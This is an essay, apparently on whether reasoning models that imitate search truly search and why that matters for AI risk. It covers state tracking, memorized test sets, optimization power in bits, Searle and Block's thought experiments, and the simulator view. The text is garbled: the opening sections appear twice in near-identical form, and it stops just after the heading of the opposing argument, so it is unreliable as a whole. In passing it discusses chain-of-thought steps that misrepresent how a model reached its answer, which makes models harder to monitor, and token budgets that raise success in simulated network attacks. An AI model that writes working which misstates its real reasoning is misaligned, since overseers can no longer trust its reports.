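# Whether the difference between genuine and imitated search matters for AI risk

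## What search is, what imitating it means, and what counts as strong optimization

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before answering. Researchers call this working the chain of thought. Parts of it read like a person's notes on a puzzle, in which the model tries an option, finds that it fails, and goes back to try another. Text of this kind is *written search*, whether or not the writing contributes to an actual search.

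People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether imitated search differs from genuine search. Some hold that a model is searching if it imitates search well enough, keeping track of where it is in the problem and dropping options that score badly. Others hold that a model which has learned from human writing to produce text that looks like search cannot optimize very strongly, meaning it cannot reach results much better than the ones it learned from. The disagreement matters most for a scenario in which an AI system is unimpressive overall but optimizes hard enough on a single task, for a short time, to do great harm.

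The worry about search is older than reasoning models. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that shaped much later work on AI alignment, defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) took up that definition, found that they could not say what search was, and wrote that they hoped their essay would make other people more confused too.

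### The parts of a search

Search means generating alternatives, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to decide which to pursue and which to choose. For example, in one number puzzle, the player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. A *state* is the collection of numbers still available. A *move* replaces two of them with the result of one operation on them. *Evaluation* means judging whether the player has reached 24 or, earlier on, whether the remaining numbers look promising. *Choice* means using that judgment to decide whether to continue down the branch, drop it (*pruning*), or return to an earlier state (*backtracking*).

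The puzzle has few enough possible paths to count. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,152 for a game with four numbers. Four numbers make six pairs, and four operations on each pair make 24 first moves. The three remaining numbers allow 12 second moves and the last two allow 4, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths.

A player has to keep an accurate record of where each attempt leads, which is called *state tracking*. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) prints the record of an algorithm making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The algorithm begins with 2 × 5 = 10, which reaches the target but leaves the 3 unused. From 3 and 10 it can get only 13 or 7, so it goes back. It tries 2 × 3 = 6, reaches two more dead ends, and goes back again before finding 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. A solver that lost track of the unused 3 would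 have stopped at the first step with a wrong answer.

A step-by-step record like this one is a *search trace*. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) developed a vocabulary for writing such traces so that a language model could learn from them. Its traces include the current state, the goal, the backtracking and the check for success, but leave out the pruning rule and the heuristic, which is the rough estimate of how promising a state is (one heuristic compared the sum of the remaining numbers with the target). So a trace of a genuine search can omit the evaluation that steered it, and a reader can't conclude from the omission that the search involved no evaluation.

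A search also doesn't have to list complete solutions. NicholasKees and janus point out that people rarely do this. A chess player looks for threats, since any good plan has to deal with them, and so rules out large numbers of moves without considering them. The same method works with numbers. If one of the four numbers is a 4, a player may notice that 24 is 6 × 4 and try to make 6 from the other three, which leaves 48 of the 1,152 paths.

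*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines search more broadly, as a chain of states in which each step depends on the state before it, and which ends when some test on the current state comes out true. This definition is useful for ruling out canned text, but it includes too much. Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor meets it, because each division uses the last remainder and the method stops when the remainder is zero. Yet the method never weighs one alternative against another. Alternatives are essential to strong optimization, because a process that never has more than one option has nothing to select from.

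### How a language model comes to write a search

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

A model's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in a single pass. Nwadike and colleagues argue, from results in complexity theory, that a single pass cannot in general carry out a computation whose depth has to grow with the problem, and search is such a computation. A chain of thought can get around this limit because later passes can read intermediate results the model has already written, such as "8/8 = 1, leaving 1, 4 and 7". In an idealized analysis that Nwadike and colleagues cite, a model with enough writing steps can simulate any step-by-step computation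 of the same length. Written search can therefore be genuine search, but the analysis doesn't show whether a given model is using its chain of thought this way on a given problem.

How the model learned to write such text matters a lot. In *imitation learning*, training makes the model more likely to produce each successive token of an example, which may be a human solution or a search trace. Qin and colleagues observe that a model trained this way on search traces learns to make mistakes before fixing them, because the mistakes are part of the text.

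In *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, the model writes its own attempts, and a program checks only the final answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, which gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. In the method used in that paper, the model writes a group of attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts that did better than the rest of the group more probable. Nobody specifies what the working should look like. A habit of backing up will spread if it leads to right answers more often, and a useless habit can also survive if it does no harm.

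### Making 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8

Suppose a model is asked to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. It writes 8 + 8 + 7 + 4 = 27, which is too much, so it goes back and writes 8/8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24.

One model might write this because it compared branches. It added everything, got 27 instead of 24, and looked for something else because of that result. Another model might write it because its training data contained the puzzle and its solution, along with thousands of worked solutions in which the first attempt fails. This model had the answer from the start, and the 27 played no part in finding it. Because the two texts are identical, a reader can't use them to tell the models apart.

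The two models can be told apart by changing the numbers. If both are given 4, 4, 8 and 8, adding everything makes exactly 24, so the model that compares branches stops at the first line. A model that has learned to open with a failed sum may carry on as if the sum had failed. If one of the original 8s is instead changed to a 9, the line with 8/8 is no longer available, but 7 + 8 − 9 is 6, and 6 × 4 is 24. The searching model has a fair chance of finding this solution, while the reciting model has no memorized solution for these numbers. Researchers distinguish *direct* optimization, which works out the case at hand, from *amortized* optimization, which applies a mapping learned in advance.

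### Three meanings of "imitated"

The claim that a model only imitates search can mean at least three things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

It can mean that **the text does not describe what produced the answer**, and there is good evidence that this happens. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports a case in which Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without a chain of thought, the model answered 2019, which is wrong. With one, it correctly answered 2018, although the chain of thought contained little more than a restatement of the question and a plan to look up the answer. The model still answered correctly when the researchers replaced that text with a meaningless string of similar length, but it failed with a very short string. The most likely explanation is that the extra tokens gave the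 model more steps of computation and their content did not matter. This is only one question, but it shows that written reasoning can help without describing anything.

The mismatch varies with the problem. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while it was still writing. On exam questions that mostly call for recall, the classifiers could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On hard graduate-level science questions, the answer tended to emerge in the activations and the text together.

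In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in one step of a model's working and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed, both with the earlier steps intact and with those altered too. They call a step *decorative* if it makes almost no difference. By this measure, more than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese model, wrote on a set of competition mathematics problems were decorative. I would not read that figure as a count of fake search, though, and the 24 puzzle shows why.

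## What search is, what imitating it means, and what counts as strong optimization

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at length, before they answer. Researchers call this working the chain of thought. Some of it reads as if the model were solving a puzzle on paper, trying an option, finding that it fails, then going back to try another. In this report, *written search* means text of this kind, whether or not the model is actually searching by writing it.

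People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether the difference between genuine and imitated search matters. Some think that a model is searching if it imitates search well enough, keeping track of where it is in the problem and dropping options that score badly. Others think that a model which has learned from human writing what search looks like cannot optimize very strongly, meaning that it cannot reach results much better than the ones it learned from. The disagreement matters most for the scenario in which an AI system that is unimpressive overall optimizes hard enough on a single task, for a short time, to do great harm.

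The worry about search predates reasoning models. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that shaped much later work on AI alignment, defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) examined that definition, found that they could not say what search was, and wrote that they hoped their essay would make other people more confused too.

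### The parts of a search

To search is to generate alternatives, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to decide which to pursue and which to choose. For example, in one number puzzle the player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. A *state* is the collection of numbers still available. A *move* replaces two of them with the result of one operation on them. *Evaluation* means checking whether the player has reached 24 or, earlier on, judging whether the remaining numbers look promising. *Choice* means using that evaluation to decide whether to go deeper, drop the branch (*pruning*), or return to an earlier state (*backtracking*).

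A puzzle with four numbers has only 1,152 possible paths, according to *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025). Four numbers make six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, so there are 24 first moves. The three numbers that remain allow 12 second moves, and the last two allow 4, so the total is 24 × 12 × 4.

A player also has to keep an accurate record of where each attempt leads, which is called *state tracking*. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes an algorithm making 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. The algorithm begins with 2 × 5 = 10, but this leaves the 3 unused. From 3 and 10 it gets only 13 and 7, so it goes back. It then tries 2 × 3 = 6, reaches two more dead ends, goes back again, and finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. A solver that lost track of the unused 3 would have stopped at the first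 step with a wrong answer.

A *search trace* is a step-by-step record of such a run. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) developed a vocabulary for writing traces that a language model could learn from. Their traces include the current state, the goal, the backtracking and the check for success, but leave out the pruning rule and the heuristic, a rough estimate of how promising a state is (one of theirs compared the sum of the remaining numbers with the target). So a trace that shows no evaluation may still record a genuine search that was guided by one.

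A search also doesn't have to list complete solutions. NicholasKees and janus point out that people rarely search that way. A chess player looks for threats, since any good plan has to deal with them, and so rules out many moves without considering each one. Similarly, a player trying to make 24 from four numbers, one of which is a 4, may notice that 24 is 6 × 4 and try to make 6 from the other three, which leaves 48 of the 1,152 paths.

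*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines search more broadly, as a chain of states that ends when some test on the current state comes out true. Both the next step and the stopping point must depend on what has happened so far. This definition is useful for ruling out canned text, but it includes too much. Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor qualifies, because each division uses the last remainder and the method stops when the remainder is zero, yet it never compares alternatives. Alternatives are essential to strong optimization, because a process that never has more than one option has nothing to select from.

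### How a language model comes to write a search

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It passes everything written so far through a fixed number of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

The fixed number of layers limits what a model can compute in a single pass. Nwadike and colleagues argue, from results in complexity theory, that a single pass cannot in general carry out a computation whose depth has to grow with the problem, as it does in search. A chain of thought can get around this limit because later passes can read the intermediate results the model has written, such as "8/8 = 1, leaving 1, 4 and 7". In an idealized analysis that they cite, a model with enough writing steps can simulate any step-by-step computation of the same length. Written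 search can therefore be genuine search, but this doesn't establish whether a given model uses its chain of thought this way on a given problem.

Much depends on how the model learned to write such text. In *imitation learning*, training adjusts the model to make each token of an example more probable given the tokens before it, even where the example takes a wrong turn. The example may be a human solution or a search trace. Qin and colleagues observe that models trained on traces learn to make mistakes and then fix them, because the traces contain the mistakes too.

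In *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, by contrast, the model writes its own attempts, and a program checks only the final answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the method it uses, the model writes a group of attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts that outscore the rest of the group more probable. Because nobody specifies what the working should look like, a habit of backtracking will spread if it leads to right answers more often, and a useless habit can survive if it doesn't make right answers less likely.

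### Making 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8

Suppose a model receives the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. It first writes that 8 + 8 + 7 + 4 = 27 is too much and that it will go back. Then it writes 8/8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24.

One model might write this because it compared branches. It added all the numbers, found that 27 didn't match the target of 24, and looked for something else as a result. Another model might write it because its training data included the puzzle and its solution, along with thousands of worked solutions in which the first attempt fails. This second model had the answer from the start, and the 27 played no part in finding it. The two texts are identical, so a reader can't tell the models apart from the text alone.

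Changing the puzzle might show which model is searching. If both models are given 4, 4, 8 and 8, adding all the numbers makes exactly 24, so the model that compares branches stops at the first line. A model that has learned to open with a failed sum may carry on as if the sum had failed. If one of the original 8s is changed to a 9 instead, the solution using 8/8 is no longer available, but 7 + 8 − 9 is 6, and 6 × 4 is 24. The searching model has a fair chance of finding this, while the reciting model has no memorized solution to repeat. Researchers call working out the case at hand *direct* optimization and applying a mapping learned in advance *amortized* optimization.

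### Three meanings of "imitated"

The complaint that a model only imitates search can mean at least three things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

Imitating search can mean that the text does not describe what produced the answer. *Thinking to Recall (2026)* reports a case in which Google's model Gemini-2.5-Flash was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without a chain of thought, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With one, it correctly answered 2018, although the chain of thought did little more than restate the question and plan to look the answer up. The researchers then replaced that text with a dummy string of similar length, and the model still got the year right. With a very short string, it failed. The most likely explanation is that the extra tokens gave the model more steps of computation and their content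 did not matter. This is only one question, but it shows that a written chain of thought can help even when it describes nothing.

The mismatch varies with the problem. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while it was still writing. On exam questions that mostly call for recall, the classifiers could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On hard graduate-level science questions, that gap was much smaller.

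Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in one step of a model's working at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. They call a step *decorative* if altering it makes almost no difference. By this measure, more than 30% of the steps that the large model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a standard set of mathematics problems were decorative. This percentage doesn't measure how much search was fake, because a dead end that was a real part of the search can also count as decorative. If the 27 were changed to 29 in the working of the model that really did compare branches, the sum would still miss 24, the model would still go back, and the answer would stay the same.

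The complaint can also mean that the model learned the skill from examples. That describes the model's history, and we can infer little from it about what the model does now. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on traces from 12 search strategies, and it solved about 51% of puzzles with combinations of numbers it had not seen. The model had copied its way of searching, but it had no stored answers to these puzzles. Practically every reasoning model starts from human text, so nearly all of them are imitators in this sense, and the word does little to distinguish one from another.

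It can also mean that the model recalled the answer instead of working it out. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem in a popular test set. The model completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. Meta's Llama3.1-8B scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. In one example, a related Qwen model saw less than half of a question about powers of 2, supplied the rest, and wrote a clear derivation of the correct answer. A model that has memorized a question word for word has very probably also memorized the solution printed beside it, but completing the question proves only that the model memorized the question, which it could then have solved.

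A system can imitate search in one of these senses without doing so in the others. A model could recall an answer and accurately report that it did, writing "I have seen this puzzle before, and the answer is (7 − 8/8) × 4". Another could work out the answer in its internal layers and then write a textbook derivation with a dead end added for show, which would misrepresent how it found the answer even though it computed the answer afresh. A third could learn from human examples how to compare branches, and then compare them and write down what it finds. Only recall directly limits what a system can achieve, because it confines the system to what was already in its training data. Misleading text mainly makes the system harder to monitor.

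### Optimization power in bits

To say that a system optimizes strongly, one needs a scale. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in 2008: Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* ranks all possible outcomes by preference and asks what share of them is at least as good as the one the system reached. The smaller the share, the more powerful the optimization. In bits,

optimization power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

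Reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes counts as 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power. One in a million is about 20 bits and one in a trillion about 40. The puzzle with 4, 7, 8 and 8 has 1,152 paths if the player always subtracts the smaller number from the larger and divides the larger by the smaller, and 11 of those paths end in 24. A player who picked paths at random would succeed about once in 105 tries, so solving the puzzle counts as about 6.7 bits.

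The number of bits depends on the chosen preference ordering and the chosen way of counting outcomes. The same solution scores far more bits if we count all strings of symbols that one could type instead of all legal paths. So a figure in bits means little unless we know what it counts, and comparisons are safe only within one task. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and treats it as an ideal to measure against.

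The scale also does not account for effort. One commenter on the post objected that it leaves out the number of trials. Another thought that finding the highest peak among many hills should count for more than climbing a single hill, even if the two spots are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to measure how much effort something takes. The model that searched for 24 and the model that recited it both score 6.7 bits, so the score does not show which one searched. But harm depends on the outcome, so a scale based only on outcomes is the right one for assessing harm.

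### Strong-optimization episodes

A *strong-optimization episode* is one bounded run in which a system achieves results far beyond its own usual level. For example, a system might ordinarily reach the best thousandth of outcomes on a task (about 10 bits of optimization) but once reach the best billionth (about 30 bits). The system need not be good at anything else or able to repeat the result easily.

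An otherwise weak system might have such an episode simply because someone gives it much more computation for one task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this effect. Without changing the models themselves, they gave them compute budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than published tests usually allow, summarized earlier work when it grew too long for the model to take in, and allowed repeated submissions. Performance on difficult mathematics, command-line tasks and expert questions kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, though the gains were weaker on other tests. A system's "usual level" therefore depends partly on how much its users are willing to spend.

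Larger token budgets also improve performance on dangerous tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% in simulated attacks on computer networks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special technical skill to get these gains. In AISI's other cyber tests, models solved some of the harder tasks only late in long runs.

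None of this proves that the models were searching. As the Pennington case shows, extra tokens can help a model recall a fact, not just work something out. Some of the gains also came with outside feedback. In half of the main experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, and in all of their cyber tests, the models found out whether they had succeeded, so they did not have to judge this themselves.

AISI also found that tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, it compared the time each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, and the results showed a good deal of scatter. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models kept improving at large token budgets, while older ones gained much less. A large budget may therefore be enough to produce an episode in a system that is weak because it normally runs on a small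 one, but it will probably help little if the system is weak because it cannot make use of what it has already tried.

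## The case that good enough imitation of search is search

The case for counting a good imitation of search as search is a form of functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it brings about in turn. Applied to search, the argument runs:

1. Whether a process is search depends only on whether it generates alternatives, evaluates them and chooses by the evaluations.
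2. A process that tracks state, prunes by evaluation and generalizes to new problems does those things.
3. So any process that meets these three conditions is search, however it came to meet them.

The first premise is close to a definition, and people who reject functionalism about minds can still accept it about search. Chess programs, for example, have searched for decades, though hardly anyone thinks they understand chess. Most of the dispute is about the second premise.

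**State tracking** ensures that the model evaluates the position it has actually reached. In the 24 puzzle, a model fails this condition if it keeps counting an 8 it has already used. Models can fail to different degrees. If a model slips on average once in fifty steps, and the slips are independent, it will get through a five-step search without a slip about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step search only about 13% of the time.

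**Pruning by evaluation** requires that a model's evaluations of its options affect which ones it drops. A model fails if it drops the same options however it evaluates them, like the model that had learned to start the 24 puzzle with a failed sum. One can test this by making an option better or worse, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model's decision changes.

The **generalization** criterion is meant to rule out stored answers. A model fails it if its performance collapses on new problems, as Qwen's did when Wu and colleagues tested it on problems newer than the famous test set.

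The phrase "however it came to meet them" means that a system's training doesn't settle what the system does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* defends this point by analogy with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Its AI example is how Anthropic's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Anthropic's researchers found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Training on next-token prediction produced this mechanism, a small piece of state tracking that nobody designed.

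The same kind of training can also reward looking ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that predicts the next move in a chess game better by working out how the opponent would respond. This is a reason to think imitation could produce search, but it is weak evidence that it has done so in any particular model, because a model can also predict many chess moves from surface patterns.

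### Storms, sums and searches

The best-known objection to treating a simulation as the real thing comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle argued that we have no more reason to think a computer simulation of understanding understands anything than to think a simulated fire will burn down the neighborhood. In the paper's main thought experiment, Searle sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. He produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding Chinese, and concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either.

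Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who reprinted Searle's article in their 1981 anthology *The Mind's I*, are associated with the reply that simulating some things, such as arithmetic, is the same as doing them. A program that simulates a calculator adding 7 and 5 gets 12, and this answer is as useful as a real calculator's. Hauser's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* starts from the same observation, that a pocket calculator seems really to calculate, even though most people would deny that it thinks. Searle himself grants in his article that a desk adding machine has calculating capacities and denies only that it has intentionality, the property of being about something. He and these critics therefore agree that machines can do arithmetic, but disagree about whether understanding takes something more.

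Simulating a search, like simulating a sum, amounts to doing it. A simulated storm soaks nobody because it moves no water, but a search ends in a choice, which is information and stays the same when someone copies it out of the simulation. If a program simulates a chess player well enough to find a winning move, a person can play that move on a wooden board and win. The definition of search also doesn't require the searcher to understand the options. With the right rule book, Searle could search for chess moves in his Chinese room without knowing that the symbols stood for chess pieces.

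This only works if the simulation reproduces the operations of a search, but "simulate" can also mean depicting something from the outside. A novelist can write that a detective weighed the evidence against every suspect for an hour and then named the butler, even if the novelist picked the butler before inventing the other suspects and never weighed any evidence. Written search could likewise depict a search without performing one, and the three conditions are meant to tell the two cases apart.

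A simulated search is also limited in what it can find out. A solver can check for itself that 6 × 4 is 24, but without a real test it can only predict whether a new compound dissolves in water, and the prediction is only as good as its knowledge of chemistry. A process that compares a thousand compounds this way is still searching, but the compound it ranks highest may fail in the laboratory.

### A machine that looks everything up

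Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the standard example of a perfect imitation produced by a very simple process. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that match all three lines so far, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

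The machine searches its list only in the everyday sense of looking for a match. It doesn't search in the sense used here, because it picks at random among the matches and never compares replies by quality.

Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. For search, this supports the first premise, because what a process does includes what it does internally. People sometimes treat Block's conclusion as an objection to functionalism, and Block, who has doubts about functionalism, hoped it would be one. But Block agrees that history is irrelevant. If the same machine had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, Block would call it just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Block would also call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

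The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block roughly estimated that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block did not think this mattered, because the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence.

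Anyone who has to judge an actual system can ask for more than that. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants Block's point in principle and then works out how long a conversation a table could survive if it had to fit in the universe. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than about 10<sup>200</sup> bits. The table needs an entry for every conversation, and each extra bit of text doubles the number of conversations, so the longest conversation the table can cover is about

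log₂(10<sup>200</sup>) ≈ 670 bits.

English carries roughly one bit per character, so the table runs out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, cut the time limit further, to about 27 seconds, by accounting for how long a signal needs to cross such an enormous store. A stricter physical bound on how much information a region can hold lowers this to about 18 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, the limit is less than six seconds.

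A short conversation can expose a lookup table only if the judge is free to ask anything. Shieber compares the test to throwing darts at random at a board to find out how much of it is red. Suppose a system can handle no more than half of all possible questions. The chance that it answers more than 75 of 100 random questions correctly is at most about 1 in 500, and the chance that it answers more than 750 of 1,000 correctly is at most about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. A fairly small sample therefore gives good evidence of how the system would handle questions nobody asked, and a table would have to cover those too.

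The sample is very weak evidence if its questions come from a range that the system's makers prepared for. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". The same problem can arise unintentionally when a model has memorized the test set.

The size argument rules out memorization for some games and puzzles but not others. If players of the 24 puzzle draw numbers from 1 to 13, as with playing cards, there are only 1,820 possible sets of four numbers. A model could easily memorize a solution for every set that has one, so a high score proves little. In four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, each of the 36 cells can be empty or hold one of two colors, which gives at most 3<sup>36</sup>, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, arrangements. More than 10<sup>16</sup> of these can arise when players take turns. A very large data center could store a move for each of them, but a model with a trillion parameters would have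 to fit more than 10,000 arrangements into every parameter. If such a model plays well from positions drawn at random, it isn't looking up a memorized move for each one.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) disputes that such a table, if it existed, would be mindless. He points out that it might be an "optimized" version of an intelligent program. Automatic rules could replace more and more of the program's computation with stored results until only the table remained. McDermott thinks we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we were willing to credit to the original program.

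That may be right about mental states, but I think applying it to search would obscure when the comparing happened, which is important. Suppose a program spends the night searching thousands of chess positions and stores the best move it finds for each in a table. Looking up a move the next morning involves no search, which makes this the purest form of amortized optimization. The moves in the table are exactly as good as those the search found, but the table has no moves for positions that weren't stored.

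### A short rule that never compares

Ruling out a lookup table doesn't show that a model is searching. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With ten stones left, a player who searches might try each of the three moves, work out the opponent's replies, and find that taking two wins. Another player might know the trick of leaving a multiple of four, and so take two to leave eight without searching.

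The trick also works with 1,000,002 stones. It needs almost no memory and wins from every winnable position. A tester could try thousands of random piles, as Shieber recommends, and correctly conclude that neither player was using a table, but could not tell which one was searching.

So the second premise needs the other two conditions. The player with the trick tracks state, since this game only requires counting the stones, but fails on pruning because the player considers only one option.

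Changing the goal can show this. Suppose the player who takes the last stone now loses. A player who searches can judge the same moves by the new rule and will find that it is best to leave one stone more than a multiple of four, while a player who relies on the old trick will keep leaving multiples of four and lose to any competent opponent. Changing the goal is a harder test than changing the size of the pile, because a rule that handles every position may still work for only one goal.

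This test isn't perfect either, because someone could learn both tricks, along with a third for games in which players may take up to four stones. Block expected something similar of conversation machines and suggested that programmers might find many ways to shrink the table without making the machine any smarter. Whenever a tester who only watches behavior invents a new variation, a skeptic can imagine a slightly longer list of rules that covers it. After enough variations that explanation becomes hard to believe, but behavior alone never strictly rules it out.

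More direct evidence would come from inside the process. In a footnote, Block suggests that intelligent symbol-manipulating systems differ from unintelligent ones in that the causal relations among their states mirror those among our mental states. In search, a low score should cause the model to drop an option, and a researcher can test this by raising the score. If the model then keeps the option, the evaluation had some effect on the choice, but if the model still drops it, that particular evaluation probably had none.

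None of this makes the player with the trick a worse player. Block quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert "the exponential explosion of search". By that standard, a good rule is better than any amount of looking ahead. Search has the advantage on problems for which the system has no rule, including most unsolved problems.

### Simulators and their characters

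With a language model, it is also hard to decide what would be doing the searching. In September 2022 janus, who co-wrote *Searching for Search*, published an essay called *Simulators*, which has shaped much of the discussion since. It compares a model like GPT to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person pursuing a goal, another pursuing the opposite goal, and a rock, but the laws themselves aren't pursuing anything. Similarly, a model trained to predict text can continue a story about a schemer or a saint. janus calls the model a *simulator* and the characters it writes *simulacra*.

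According to Astral Codex Ten, early writers on AI alignment expected advanced AI to be an agent with its own goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions, but the early GPT models were none of these. janus describes a user who got a dumb answer from a model, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. The model was continuing a text both times, but only the second text called for a clever speaker. On this view, ChatGPT is still a simulator, but its training has led it to play one character, a helpful assistant, nearly all the time.

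For search, the important claim is that a simulated planner still plans. Suppose the model is writing the thoughts of a skilled planner facing a problem that isn't in the training data. To continue the text convincingly, the model has to produce the kind of plan the planner would. If the text keeps an accurate record of the situation, compares several plans and rejects the weak ones because they are weak, then the process that writes the character meets all three conditions. If the resulting plan is good, it is as useful to a reader as to the character.

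A simulator could therefore be dangerous without having goals of its own. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, someone asks a model for the best way to obtain paperclips. If the model takes "best" literally, it may have to work out what an agent that cared only about paperclips would do, and a careless user might carry out the answer. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* adds that when a model trained purely on human text predicts power-seeking behavior, the behavior is aimed at gaining power for the character, not the simulator. That distinction matters for whether the model itself has goals to hide, but it has much less effect on what happens once someone has followed the plan.

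Critics of this picture object that a simulator need not contain any parts that search. They argue that the term "simulator" describes a model's output and reveals little about its internals. The model may be closer to a fuzzy lookup table, with a vast number of mostly shallow patterns that each nudge the probabilities of the next token. As evidence, they note that researchers can apply one simple conversion to the activations in a model's middle layers and get a rough guess at the next token. That fits a model that gradually refines a guess better than one that first simulates a scene and then translates it into words. Defenders answer that the predictions still have to come from something like the state of the scene, and that each layer might update the scene and the guess together.

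The functionalist argument is about the whole process, which usually includes thousands of passes through the network and all the text written along the way. The critics may well be right about a single pass, but no single neuron in a chess player's brain compares two moves either. Since later passes can use the text that earlier ones produced, even a model made entirely of shallow patterns could search, with each pass doing a small part of the work.

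This defense concedes that a model isn't searching if its passes are shallow and its chain of thought doesn't affect its answers, even if its output reads like the notes of someone searching. It also fits poorly with the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which requires a search and an objective inside the system. In a simulator of this sort, researchers might find both only in the text the network writes.

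Block's paper describes another machine that bears on simulated planners, a robot double of you whose computer brain holds a complete description of your psychology. When someone asks the robot a question, the computer deduces from the description what you would say, and the robot says it. Block thought it "hardly obvious" that manipulating descriptions of your thinking is itself thinking, although Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far.

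Suppose the robot is playing chess in your place. If the computer works through the description step by step, it has to work out how you would rate each move and which you would rate highest, so it compares moves, whatever else may be missing. But the computer could also take a shortcut. If you nearly always castle early, it can predict castling without rating any moves. Shortcuts like this predict a player's habits well, but they fail in the positions where you would have stopped to think.

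## The case that imitation limits optimization power

People who doubt that imitation can lead to strong optimization argue that training on human text rewards a model only for matching what people wrote. A model that keeps improving at this task therefore becomes more like the people who wrote the text, and nothing in the training pushes it to surpass them.

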